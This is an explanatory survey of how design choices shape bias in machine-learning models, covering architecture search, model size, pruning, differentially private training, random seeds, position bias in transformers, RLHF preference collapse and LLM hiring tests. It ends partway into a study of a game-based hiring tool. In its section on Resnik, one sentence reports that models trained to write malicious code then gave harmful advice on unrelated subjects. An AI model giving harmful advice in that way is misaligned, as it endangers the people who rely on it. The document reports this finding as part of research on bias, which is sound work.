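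### A search for fairer face-recognition networks

Face identification software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, then looks for the stored photograph with the most similar list. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2022), Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues trained 29 network architectures on gender-balanced parts of two photograph collections, CelebA and VGGFace2. They also varied the loss function, optimizer and step size, for a total of 355 training runs.

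They counted an error whenever the closest match to a photograph showed someone else. To measure fairness, they gave each photograph a rank, which is the number of pictures of other people that came closer to it than a picture of the right person. The gap is the difference between the average ranks of men and women.

Accurate networks were not reliably fair. Among models with an error below 30%, the correlation between error and the gap between groups was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. The researchers then ran an automated search for networks that were both accurate and fair. They started from DPN, an existing architecture that had the lowest error, and let the search replace each of three operations in its repeating block with one of nine options, which gives 729 possible architectures. The search chose the loss function, optimizer and step size at the same time.

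| Network | Training photographs | Error | Gap in average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | VGGFace2 | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| DPN | VGGFace2 | 3.56% | 0.27 |
| ReXNet | VGGFace2 | 4.09% | 0.27 |
| Swin | VGGFace2 | 5.47% | 0.38 |
| Found by the search (fairest of three) | CelebA | 3.22% | 1.96 |
| ArcFace | CelebA | 11.30% | 4.6 |

The improvement on VGGFace2 is small, and because Dooley and colleagues retrained the leading networks only three times each, the difference between 0.23 and 0.27 could be chance. The improvement on CelebA looks much larger, but the paper also gives ArcFace's error as 4.35%, which would make the new network's accuracy advantage far smaller.

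The results held up fairly well on other photographs. The researchers tested the networks on AgeDB, a collection they had not used in the search, and compared accuracy across four age groups. The network found with VGGFace2 was 80.0% accurate, with a still large gap of 18.8 points between its best and worst age groups. Two versions of DPN were 71.9% and 61.3% accurate, with gaps of 22.5 and 21.1 points. On a collection with race labels, the new networks beat every existing one on both accuracy and fairness in five of ten comparisons, and no existing network beat them on both in the other five. Although the search considered only sex, it also found networks that were somewhat fairer by age and race.

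### Are the biases inherent in the architecture?

The gap changed while the training photographs stayed the same, so design contributed to it. Dooley and colleagues go further and conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves", which suggests that an architecture has a fixed amount of bias wherever it is used.

Their own results count against this, because the best settings differed between architectures and the same network could look fair with one loss function and optimizer but unfair with another. The ranking also depended on the data. Versions of DPN, TNT, ReXNet, VoVNet and ResNet offered the best trade-offs between error and fairness on CelebA, but only DPN and ReXNet did so on VGGFace2. Because the search changed architecture and training settings together, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the architecture.

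The paper also cites an earlier finding that untrained face-recognition networks, whose weights are random, show the same biases as trained ones. Training data therefore cannot be the only source of these biases. The test photographs could also contribute, because women's hair may hide more of the face.

A further experiment examined why the new networks were fairer. A small classifier correctly predicted a person's sex from the last layer of the new VGGFace2 network 70% of the time, compared with 86–91% for three versions of DPN. This fits the idea that the new network relies less on sex to recognize people but, as with the X-ray models, does not prove that using information about sex caused the gap.

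The gap depends on the particular combination of architecture, training settings and data. Engineers still have a reason to compare several networks for fairness before choosing one, but the fairest network in one project may not be the fairest in the next.

### When a larger model hurts the minority

Researchers have studied model size more than any other design choice, and their results seem to conflict. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different widths to recognize blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare. They divided each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so that blond men as a group counted as much as each other group. The narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. As the networks grew wider, average error fell, but the worst group's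 error rose above 60%.

The large networks had classified every training picture correctly, including those of blond men. Sagawa and colleagues argue that the networks did this by learning the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions. Suppose there are 3,000 training examples, 300 of them from a minority for which the shortcut is wrong, and the core feature is noisy enough to mislead on 20% of all examples. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorize 300 examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorize 600. If training favours solutions that need less memorizing, the model will learn the shortcut and misclassify new members of the minority.

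Giving minority examples extra weight does not prevent this in a large model. Once the model has memorized those examples, their loss is almost zero, and it stays almost zero when multiplied by 100. A small model cannot memorize them, so it can lower the weighted loss only by learning the core feature.

Discarding examples from the larger groups worked better than reweighting. If engineers keep only 300 majority examples in the illustration, a model that uses the shortcut has to memorize 300 examples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorize only 120, so the model relies on the core feature instead. On CelebA, the researchers cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the pictures. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The small network trained on all the pictures had a worst-group error of 25.6% and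 an average error of 11.3%.

In simulations, larger models did harm only when the majority group was large enough and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, the large models did best. The accompanying proof assumes a far more extreme majority of at least 2,000 in every 2,001 examples.

The harm also depended on the reweighting, since without it Sagawa and colleagues' models did badly on the worst group at every size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) used ordinary training on images and text and found that larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group. For pretrained networks distinguishing waterbirds from land birds, going from 18 layers to 152 reduced worst-group error by about 18%, while for networks trained from scratch it did not change. In *How does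 overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) prove that extra parameters always help the minority in a simplified model where the two groups follow different rules. The results are compatible because a larger model can lose the benefit of reweighting and still do no worse than a small model trained without it.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match pictures with written descriptions. In 26 comparisons where only size differed, the larger model was more accurate on ImageNet, a general test, in 25 cases, and by 2.63 points on average. Its worst-group accuracy, however, was on average 0.56 points lower on the blond-hair task and 4.22 points lower on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead a model about the type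 of car. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so size had no consistent effect there.

General accuracy also predicted worst-group accuracy poorly. Two of the models scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet but 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst UrbanCars group. Training data was a better predictor than model size. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on that group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two sets of models also differed in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

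### What pruning does to rare and difficult cases

Engineers often shrink a network by pruning it, which means deleting the weights that seem to matter least, usually those closest to zero. They can also quantize it by storing each weight with fewer digits. Both methods can make a network much smaller with little loss of average accuracy.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, used the blond-hair task again. Deleting 95% of the model's weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the false positive rate (the share of people without blond hair whom the model labels blond) rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. They link this to the scarcity of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training pictures, compared with 14% for blond women.

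These percentages are relative to where each group started. The table below converts them into error rates, and the result is less clear.

| Type of error | Group | Before pruning | After deleting 95% of weights | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond, called blond | Men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 49.5% |
| Not blond, called blond | Women | 4.12% | 4.38% | 6.3% |
| Blond, called not blond | Men | 62.65% | 67.9% | 8.4% |
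| Blond, called not blond | Women | 19.09% | 26.8% | 40.3% |

The large relative increase for men amounts to less than half a percentage point, and it affects men without blond hair, who are not rare in the data. Blond men, the rare group, lost 5.3 points, and blond women lost 7.7. The overall error rate rose by about a quarter for each sex. So pruning distributed its errors unevenly, but this experiment doesn't show that it always hurts the rarest group most. The effect on older men is more worrying, because their false positive rate doubled, from 1.1% to 2.3%.

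Hooker and colleagues also propose a way to find the affected people without group labels. They trained 30 ordinary and 30 compressed networks and picked out the pictures whose most common prediction differed between the two sets. Pruning 95% of the weights changed that prediction for 5,057 pictures, and quantizing to 8 bits changed it for about 400. Even the ordinary networks were right only about half the time on such pictures, and rare kinds of people were over-represented in them. An auditor could therefore start by checking who is in these pictures.

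Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain why some groups lose more. Let θ be the trained weights and θ′ the weights after pruning. For a group a, they prove that, apart from smaller terms,

increase in loss ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖θ′ − θ‖ + ½ × λ × ‖θ′ − θ‖²

Here g is the slope of the group's own loss at the trained weights, and λ is the greatest curvature of that loss. The size of the change, ‖θ′ − θ‖, is the same for every group, so differences between groups come from g and λ.

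Training ends where the slope of the average loss is zero, but the slope for each group may not be zero. In the home-care example, 90% of patients needed 10 days, 10% needed 20, and the prediction with the lowest squared error was 11. The slope there is 2 × (11 − 10) = 2 for the majority and 2 × (11 − 20) = −18 for the minority. Weighted by group size, the two cancel, since 0.9 × 2 = 0.1 × 18. The minority's slope is nine times as steep because the minority has a ninth as many people.

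If a crude compression method rounded the stored 11 to 10, the majority's squared error would fall from 1 to 0, and the minority's would rise from 81 to 100. Tran and colleagues found a similar shift when they pruned a network that classified faces by ethnicity. Accuracy held steady or rose for white people, who made up 42% of the data, but dropped sharply for people in the category "Others", who made up 7%.

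A steep slope makes a group's error more sensitive to changes in the model, but it does not determine whether the error rises or falls. The formula therefore gives only an upper limit on the harm. If the method had changed 11 to 12 instead, the minority's error would have fallen to 64.

The curvature λ is larger for groups whose members lie near the decision boundary, because it depends partly on p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. That product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A small change in the weights can easily move a prediction from 51% to 49% and reverse the decision, but it will rarely reverse a prediction of 99%. Pruning can therefore harm a group that isn't small if its cases are hard to classify.

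Pruning more of a network doesn't always widen the gap between groups. With a smaller network and age as the protected attribute, Tran and colleagues found that the gap between the best- and worst-served age groups was 17.9 points after deleting 30% of the weights and 13.4 after deleting 90%. Their remedy, which requires the groups to have equal average losses, reduced the 13.4-point gap to 5 points when applied to the pruned network, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%.

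These pruning experiments used image classifiers from before 2025, so they are weak evidence about compressed language models. Tran and colleagues cite Xu and Hu, who studied whether compression could make generative language models fairer.

### Who pays for privacy

A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that no single record make much difference to the result. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible models O,

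Pr[training on D gives a model in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in O] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. To meet this standard, engineers usually change gradient descent in two ways. They first clip each example's gradient g, the change in the weights that the example calls for:

clipped g = g × min(1, S/‖g‖)

Clipping limits each example's gradient to a maximum length of S. The training algorithm sums the clipped gradients and adds enough random noise to hide the effect of any one of them.

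Clipping affects unusual examples most because they produce the largest gradients. Suppose a batch contains 253 common examples with gradients of length 1 and three rare ones with gradients of length 100. The rare examples supply 300 of the total length of 553. If clipping limits each gradient to length 1, they supply only 3 of 256. The noise is the same size whichever group an example belongs to, so it can easily drown out the rare examples' remaining contribution.

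Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that differentially private training reduced accuracy more for a rare handwritten digit than for a common one. They kept 500 of the 5,851 training pictures of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary network reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. With differentially private training, accuracy was 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s. Clipping the gradients alone or adding noise alone left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the loss came from the combination. After 60 passes through the data, the average gradient for 8s was still 110, compared with 11 for common digits. The network still had much to learn about 8s, but clipping and noise prevented it, and longer training did not close the gap.

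Privacy was only modest despite this large loss. With ε at 6.23, one person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 500. Larger batches narrowed the gap between digits but weakened the privacy guarantee.

The researchers found the same pattern when they made people with darker skin rare in the training data for gender classification, and tweets in African-American English rare in the data for sentiment analysis. Factors other than rarity also mattered, since the private model recognized reptiles well even though they were relatively rare in a collection of nature photographs. In a model that predicted the next word in Reddit posts, privacy reduced accuracy for people with moderately varied vocabularies and increased it for those with very small ones.

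*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) repeated the digit experiment and also tested income prediction on two sets of census records.

| Data | Group | Training examples | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with privacy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2s | 5,958 | 99.0% | 92.0% | −7.1 |
| Digits | 8s | 500 | 92.9% | 24.9% | −68.1 |
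| Adult census | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | 68.7% | −7.4 |
| Adult census | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | 88.4% | −2.8 |
| Dutch census | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | 64.8% | −15.3 |
| Dutch census | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | 72.8% | −4.7 |

The rare digit lost far more accuracy than in the 2019 experiment, although the data and the level of privacy were nearly the same, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. In the Adult records, the majority lost more accuracy. The Dutch records had no minority, but men lost over three times as much accuracy as women, which left men with the less accurate predictions instead of women.

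In every case, the group with the larger gradients lost more. Xu and colleagues put a limit on how far clipping and noise can distort a group's average gradient. For a group with b examples in the batch and a clipping limit C, in a slightly simplified version of the method, the expected distortion is at most

C/(b × ε) + (1/b) × [sum of the amounts by which the group's gradients exceed C]

The first term comes from noise and is larger for small groups. When C and ε are both 1, it is 0.01 for a group with 100 examples in the batch and 0.2 for a group with five. The second term comes from clipping and is larger for groups that the model finds difficult, whatever their size. For the digit 8, the gradients stayed large because there were few examples. For men in the census records, Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had a more complex pattern to learn.

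One proposed fix is to give groups with larger gradients a higher clipping limit. This evens out the loss of accuracy between groups, but it requires group labels and protects some groups' privacy more strongly than others'.

Training without privacy protection also carries risks for minorities. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that groups for which a shortcut fails can be about ten times as vulnerable to privacy attacks as other groups. Memorization may help explain both this vulnerability and the accuracy that minorities lose under privacy protection. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces minority examples to a small share of a network's neurons. Interfering with these neurons greatly reduced accuracy for minorities but hardly changed it for majorities. If a network handles a minority by memorizing individual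 members, protecting those members' records removes much of the information it uses for that group.

### How much depends on the random seed?

Two training runs can differ even if engineers use the same data, architecture and settings, because a program chooses the starting weights and the order of the examples at random. Ganesh and colleagues tested which of these choices makes fairness vary so much between runs. They trained a small network on US census records 50 times with both varying, 50 times with the order fixed and 50 times with the starting weights fixed. Fairness varied about as much when only the order changed as when both did, and much less when only the starting weights changed.

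Fairness also kept fluctuating within a single training run, long after overall accuracy had settled, because the examples a network has seen most recently affect it most. The predictions that changed were mainly for under-represented groups, about which the network was less certain. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 people, 50 of them from a minority, five more mistakes about the minority would lower accuracy for that group by 10 percentage points and overall accuracy by only half a point.

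In a speech language model, changing the random seed could affect gaps between groups more than changing a deliberate design choice. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six runs that differed only in their seed with runs that used different compression factors. In 23 of 30 comparisons, measures of group gaps varied more with the seed than with the compression factor. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, results from the six runs spanned a range 2.7 times as wide as the margin of error calculated from a single run.

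The seed sometimes matters less. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama language model three times on each of two datasets. Their measure of bias had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.013 for one dataset and 0.024 for the other, while the datasets' averages differed by 0.38. This measure describes the model's internal activity and averages over 24 social groups, so it may vary less between seeds than a gap in decisions about one small group.

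Repeating a training run many times is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model. Ganesh and colleagues suggest measuring how much fairness varies between passes through the data in one run, which gave a good estimate of how much it varied between runs. They also found that choosing the order of examples could improve fairness within one pass, with little effect on overall accuracy. Someone could use the same method to widen the gap between groups, even in a model trained with a fairness remedy, and inspecting the dataset would not reveal it.

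## Which biases in language models come from their design rather than their text?

The order of training examples can change how fairly a model treats a group. With language models, the order of the text in the prompt also matters. If an employer asks a model to compare two CVs, the answer may depend on which comes first, although the order has nothing to do with either applicant's ability.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Design choices can create or strengthen a bias at both stages.

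### Why early tokens gain influence

Inside a transformer, a list of numbers represents each token. In every layer, an operation called attention updates that list with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weight that token i gives to token j is

A_ij = e^(z_ij) / [sum of e^(z_ik) over every token k up to i]

where z_ij measures how well the two tokens match. The sum stops at i because of the causal mask, a rule that lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Without it, the model could look ahead at the token it is supposed to predict.

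The causal mask gives early tokens an advantage that grows from layer to layer. In the second layer, the third token attends to a second token that already contains information from the first. The first token therefore influences the third both directly and through the second. Attention weights can be small but never zero, so the first token always keeps some influence on later ones. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if information moves only through attention, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text is about.

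Two other parts of the architecture have the opposite effect. Residual connections add each token's existing list of numbers to the result of attention, which preserves more of the token's own information. Positional encoding gives the model each token's position, and common versions reduce the weight of distant tokens.

The invented example below has three tokens, and each attends equally to every token available to it. In the last two rows, residual connections supply half of each update.

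| Share of influence on the third token's final representation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, 1 layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Attention only, 3 layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| With residual connections, 1 layer | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| With residual connections, 3 layers | 45% | 25% | 30% |

In the last row, the first and last tokens both have more influence than the middle one.

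The effect of positional encoding also depends on the model's depth. If attention falls by a factor of e^m with each token of distance, Wu and colleagues calculate that the most influential token in a model with t layers is about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. When m is 0.1, that is about 95 tokens back in a 10-layer model and 285 in a 30-layer one.

### A position bias with no source in the data

Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small networks. Each input had eight labeled items followed by a query item, and the network had to give the label of an item in the same class as the query. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions. To test for position bias, the researchers put identical items in two positions, counted the label at one of them as correct, and then swapped which one counted. A network without this bias would score the same both ways.

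The networks favoured earlier positions, and the bias grew with the number of layers under every type of positional encoding. Encodings that reduce attention to distant tokens weakened the bias. The training data favoured no position, so the bias must have come from the architecture.

Training data can also add position bias. When the matching item was always first or last in training, networks with positional encoding did well at both ends and worse in the middle. Large language models show a similar pattern, known as "lost in the middle", when they search for information in a long text. The small networks didn't show this pattern when their training data were free of position bias, so Wu and colleagues conclude that data also contribute to it.

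Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute more of this pattern to the architecture. They start from a gap in the earlier theorem, which leaves out residual connections and predicts a collapse onto the first token that real models don't show. In their version, each layer passes on information according to

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

Here A is the matrix of attention weights, I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged, and λ is the share of the update that comes from attention. As layers are added, later tokens keep some influence if the sum of the layers' λ values stays finite, but the first token still comes to dominate if that sum grows without limit.

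The researchers estimated λ for each layer of ten trained models and used it to predict how much each position would influence the output. They compared these predictions with how strongly the output reacted to small changes in each input token. They measured the mismatch as how far the predicted influence would have to shift along the text to match the observed influence, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the mismatch averaged 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. For half of the models, the researchers had removed all content from the attention calculation, so the close match did not come from what the words meant.

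This is strong evidence that structure shapes influence, though the prediction also depends on training because λ comes from trained models. Influence does not necessarily lead to wrong answers, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between the two to future work.

Changing how a model calculates attention can remove the effect of document order. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that a transformer's output depends on the order of documents only because of the causal mask and positional encoding. Their method, PINE, keeps the trained weights but lets documents attend to each other in both directions and assigns positions by relevance. The output is then the same for every order, but producing it takes more computation. When models judged which of two pieces of reasoning was better, PINE raised their accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage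 points. So the architecture makes order effects possible, but training could still determine which position benefits.

### Choosing between job applicants

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 language models to choose the better of two candidates for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair had one man's name and one woman's, and the models saw every pair a second time with the names swapped. The CVs were similar in quality, and those listed first were on average no better or worse than those listed second.

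In a study Rozado first posted in May 2025, language models chose the first candidate in 63.5% of 30,690 decisions. The preference was statistically significant in 21 models, while one, a version of Gemini 2.0, favoured the second candidate. The models also chose women 56.9% of the time, so position mattered about twice as much as sex. Most of the models it tested have since been replaced.

A preference for the first CV is arbitrary, but it disadvantages a group only if that group's members tend to come later. This could easily happen if software lists applicants alphabetically, as the Toronto school boards listed their pupils. Suppose two groups are equally qualified, and members of group B come second in 70% of their comparisons with members of group A. At Rozado's rates, the model would choose the member of group B in 0.7 × 36.5% + 0.3 × 63.5%, or about 45% of cases, and the member of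 group A in 55%. This gap could arise even if the CVs were perfectly balanced and the model had no information about the groups.

The position a model favours can depend on the quality of the options. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, found that models tended to favour the first of two strong CVs but the second of two weak ones. The same reversal appeared when models chose paint colours for a child's room. The causal mask is the same for strong and weak CVs, so it cannot explain the reversal by itself, and what the models learned must affect the direction of the bias.

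In pairs with one man and one woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the favoured position 92.8% of the time, Claude 3 Haiku 84.3% and Llama 3 8B 72.3%. These rates are much higher than Rozado's, partly because Yin and colleagues picked CVs for which order changed the answer. These three models are older, but the colour tests included newer ones such as Gemini 3 Flash.

To test whether order effects only settle ties, Yin and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, and asked the same question many times. In one case, the model chose one CV 1.5 times as often as its rival, even though at temperature zero its choice had depended entirely on order. They explain that the advantage of coming first can outweigh a small preference for one candidate. If a model scores one candidate at 5.0 and another at 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2, each candidate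 wins when listed first. Shuffling the order therefore still gives the weaker candidate about half of the jobs.

Tests published in 2026 show that the problem persists, with differences between models and tasks:

- *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that all four models it tested picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first.
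- *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) finds that many systems for matching people to jobs do better when the right CV is near the front of a list.
- *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) finds that models' answers shift towards the front as the number of options grows, although the correct answers are evenly spread.
- *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) finds that swapping two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

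An employer therefore cannot assume that its model favors applicants at the top of the list, and has to test that model on the kind of comparison it will make.

### How preference training shrinks a minority view

After pretraining, many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to answers that people prefer. In the usual version, the probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

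e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores. They also penalize it for moving too far from the reference model, which is the version from before this stage, because a model that only chases scores can end up producing gibberish. The objective is

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

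Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this objective distorts people's preferences even when the reward model captures them perfectly. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β). With two possible answers and β at 1, the first has a final probability of

p = (p_ref × p_reward) / [p_ref × p_reward + (1 − p_ref) × (1 − p_reward)]

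where p_ref is its probability in the reference model and p_reward is the share of people who prefer it.

Suppose 60% of people who ask for a dinner recipe want one with meat and 40% want a vegetarian one. The reference model suggests meat 90% of the time, perhaps because most recipes in its training text contain meat. Multiplying the model's probability for each option by the share of people who prefer it gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for meat and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for vegetarian. After training, the model therefore suggests meat with a probability of 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93, which is even further from the public's 60% than the 90% it started with.

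| Reference model suggests meat | People who prefer meat | β | Trained model suggests meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| 90% | 60% | 1 | 93% |
| 10% | 60% | 1 | 14% |
| 90% | 60% | 0.1 | 99.8% |
| 90% | 60% | 0 (no penalty) | 100% |

The third row shows that the majority's preference can also be underrepresented. The distortion favours whatever the reference model already tended to produce. No setting of β gives 60% when the reference model starts at 90%, because a strong penalty leaves the result near 90% and a weak one moves it towards 100%.

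In the extreme case, the reference model gives one answer a probability of almost zero, and multiplying by people's preferences leaves it near zero however many people want it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. When they drew pairs of answers from two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, the reference probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were more even. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which makes long answers very unlikely. If so, the measurement shows less about opinions, since a model can express the same view in many wordings, each of them improbable.

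The last row of the table has a different cause. Without a penalty, the model earns the highest average reward by always giving the top-scoring answer, even if people prefer it by only 51% to 49%. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call this "preference collapse", which can cause confusion with the case where the reference model suppresses an answer. Here the reference model has no effect, so strengthening the penalty would help, but it would not help when the reference model is suppressing an answer.

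Xiao and colleagues propose a different objective, called preference matching. It replaces the penalty with a term, −log π(y), that rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. The optimal probability of each answer is then proportional to e^r and no longer depends on the reference model, so the recipe example ends at 60% and 40%. In practice, the reference model also keeps the text readable, and OPT-1.3B produced nonsense under the new objective. The researchers therefore applied the new term only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model and kept the old penalty for the rest.

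This version reduced the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68). Much of the mismatch remained, and both models are small by current standards. Matching preferences is suitable only for some questions. It makes sense for recipes, but if 40% of people preferred a wrong answer about a drug dose, a model should not give that answer 40% of the time.

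### Resnik's argument that bias is built in

The distortion in RLHF comes from a formula that developers could change. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, claims more broadly that harmful bias follows from the basic design of language models and cannot be removed without changing that design.

He compares three facts about nurses in present-day America: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue clothing at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word means. The second only happens to be true, but using it to guess someone's job is harmless. The third also happens to be true, but assuming at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit would be unacceptable in many contexts.

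Pretraining rewards a model only for giving high probability to text that people wrote. Stereotypes and useful knowledge both help with that, and nothing in the objective separates them. Resnik argues that a model's power comes from finding indirect connections between words, including words that never appear together. A stereotype therefore becomes part of the same network of connections as useful knowledge, so it is hard to remove one without damaging the other.

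Resnik expects later training to have limited success. RLHF relies on the judgements of a fairly small group of people, who have their own biases, and norms can change faster than companies release models. The penalty is also designed to keep the model close to its pretrained version. Xiao and colleagues' formula supports this point, since the reference probability remains a factor in the answer. Resnik also cites a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write malicious code and found that they then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Developers who adjust one behaviour may therefore change others without knowing it.

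Resnik's argument depends on the data too, despite his paper's title. If the text had no harmful associations, a perfect model of it would have none either. Resnik assumes that developers pretrain on a vast and largely unselected body of text, and he accepts that his conclusion could change if they selected it differently. The design is at fault because it copies associations without distinguishing between them. Position bias is a purer case of bias from design, because it appeared in networks whose training data had no such pattern.

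Another possible objection is that a model could learn to separate these facts even though its training objective doesn't. Human text includes equality laws, complaints about stereotypes and arguments over what is fair to assume, so a model that predicts such text well must learn something about which inferences people object to. Resnik accepts that models can describe the difference, but replies that a good answer to a direct question doesn't show how a model will behave elsewhere. He cites a 2024 study in which Hofmann and colleagues found that models described African Americans positively when asked about them, yet showed prejudice against people who wrote in African American English. Resnik acknowledges that he has no formal proof that models fail to learn the distinction.

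### Does later training remove the bias?

All 22 models in Rozado's study favoured women overall in hiring decisions. Given the long record of discrimination against women, one would expect the opposite if pretraining fixed a model's biases for good. But the models favoured women more strongly in professions where more women work, with a correlation of 0.48, so some trace of the existing division of labour remained. Rozado leaves open whether the preference for women comes from pretraining, later training or something else.

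Salary estimates, by contrast, favoured men in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), which gave five models 2,484 CVs in versions with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of sex and ethnicity. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and assigned role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of the gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. When both versions used the same descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

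So a model that passes a test for hiring bias might still suggest lower pay for women. Resnik compares reducing bias to squeezing a balloon, where pressure in one place makes another part bulge. These results are consistent with that view but don't establish it, because the two studies used different models and CVs.

The other studies that Keita and colleagues review are just as mixed. One from 2025 found less bias on explicit attributes such as sex and race in recent models. In the same year, Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once they added realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. This preference is hard to explain as a plain copy of historical prejudice, and it still treats equally qualified people unequally.

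This evidence counts against the idea that pretraining determines which group a model will favour. It better supports Resnik's narrower point that good behaviour on one test is a poor guide to behaviour on the next. A stereotype that remains inside a model may not matter, since the X-ray studies showed that a network can hold information without using it. But Resnik worries that nobody can predict when a language model will use such a stereotype.

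The studies by Rozado and by Keita and colleagues tested only the released versions of models, so neither can separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Giving one model the same pairs of CVs before and after its preference training, in both orders and with the names swapped, would show what each stage contributed.

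## Can a hiring tool with neutral inputs still disadvantage racial groups?

The CVs in those tests contained names, pronouns and other signs of sex and ethnicity. Some hiring tools use none of these. The company pymetrics scored job applicants on how they played online games, and tried to remove racial bias from its models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless found that about a quarter of Black people's applications were for positions where the tool recommended Black applicants much less often than applicants from another group.

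The study covers 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

### From games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. To build a model for a role, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role as examples of people who suited it. It used random profiles from its own database as examples of people who did not.

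The model therefore learned to classify people by whether they played like a current employee or a random player, which may differ from whether they would do the job well. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to include.

Each applicant received a score between 0 and 1. In the study, a score above 0.5 counted as "recommend" and a lower one as "do not recommend", although some employers used finer categories. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. A position attracted about 2,400 applications, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at applicants the models had not recommended.

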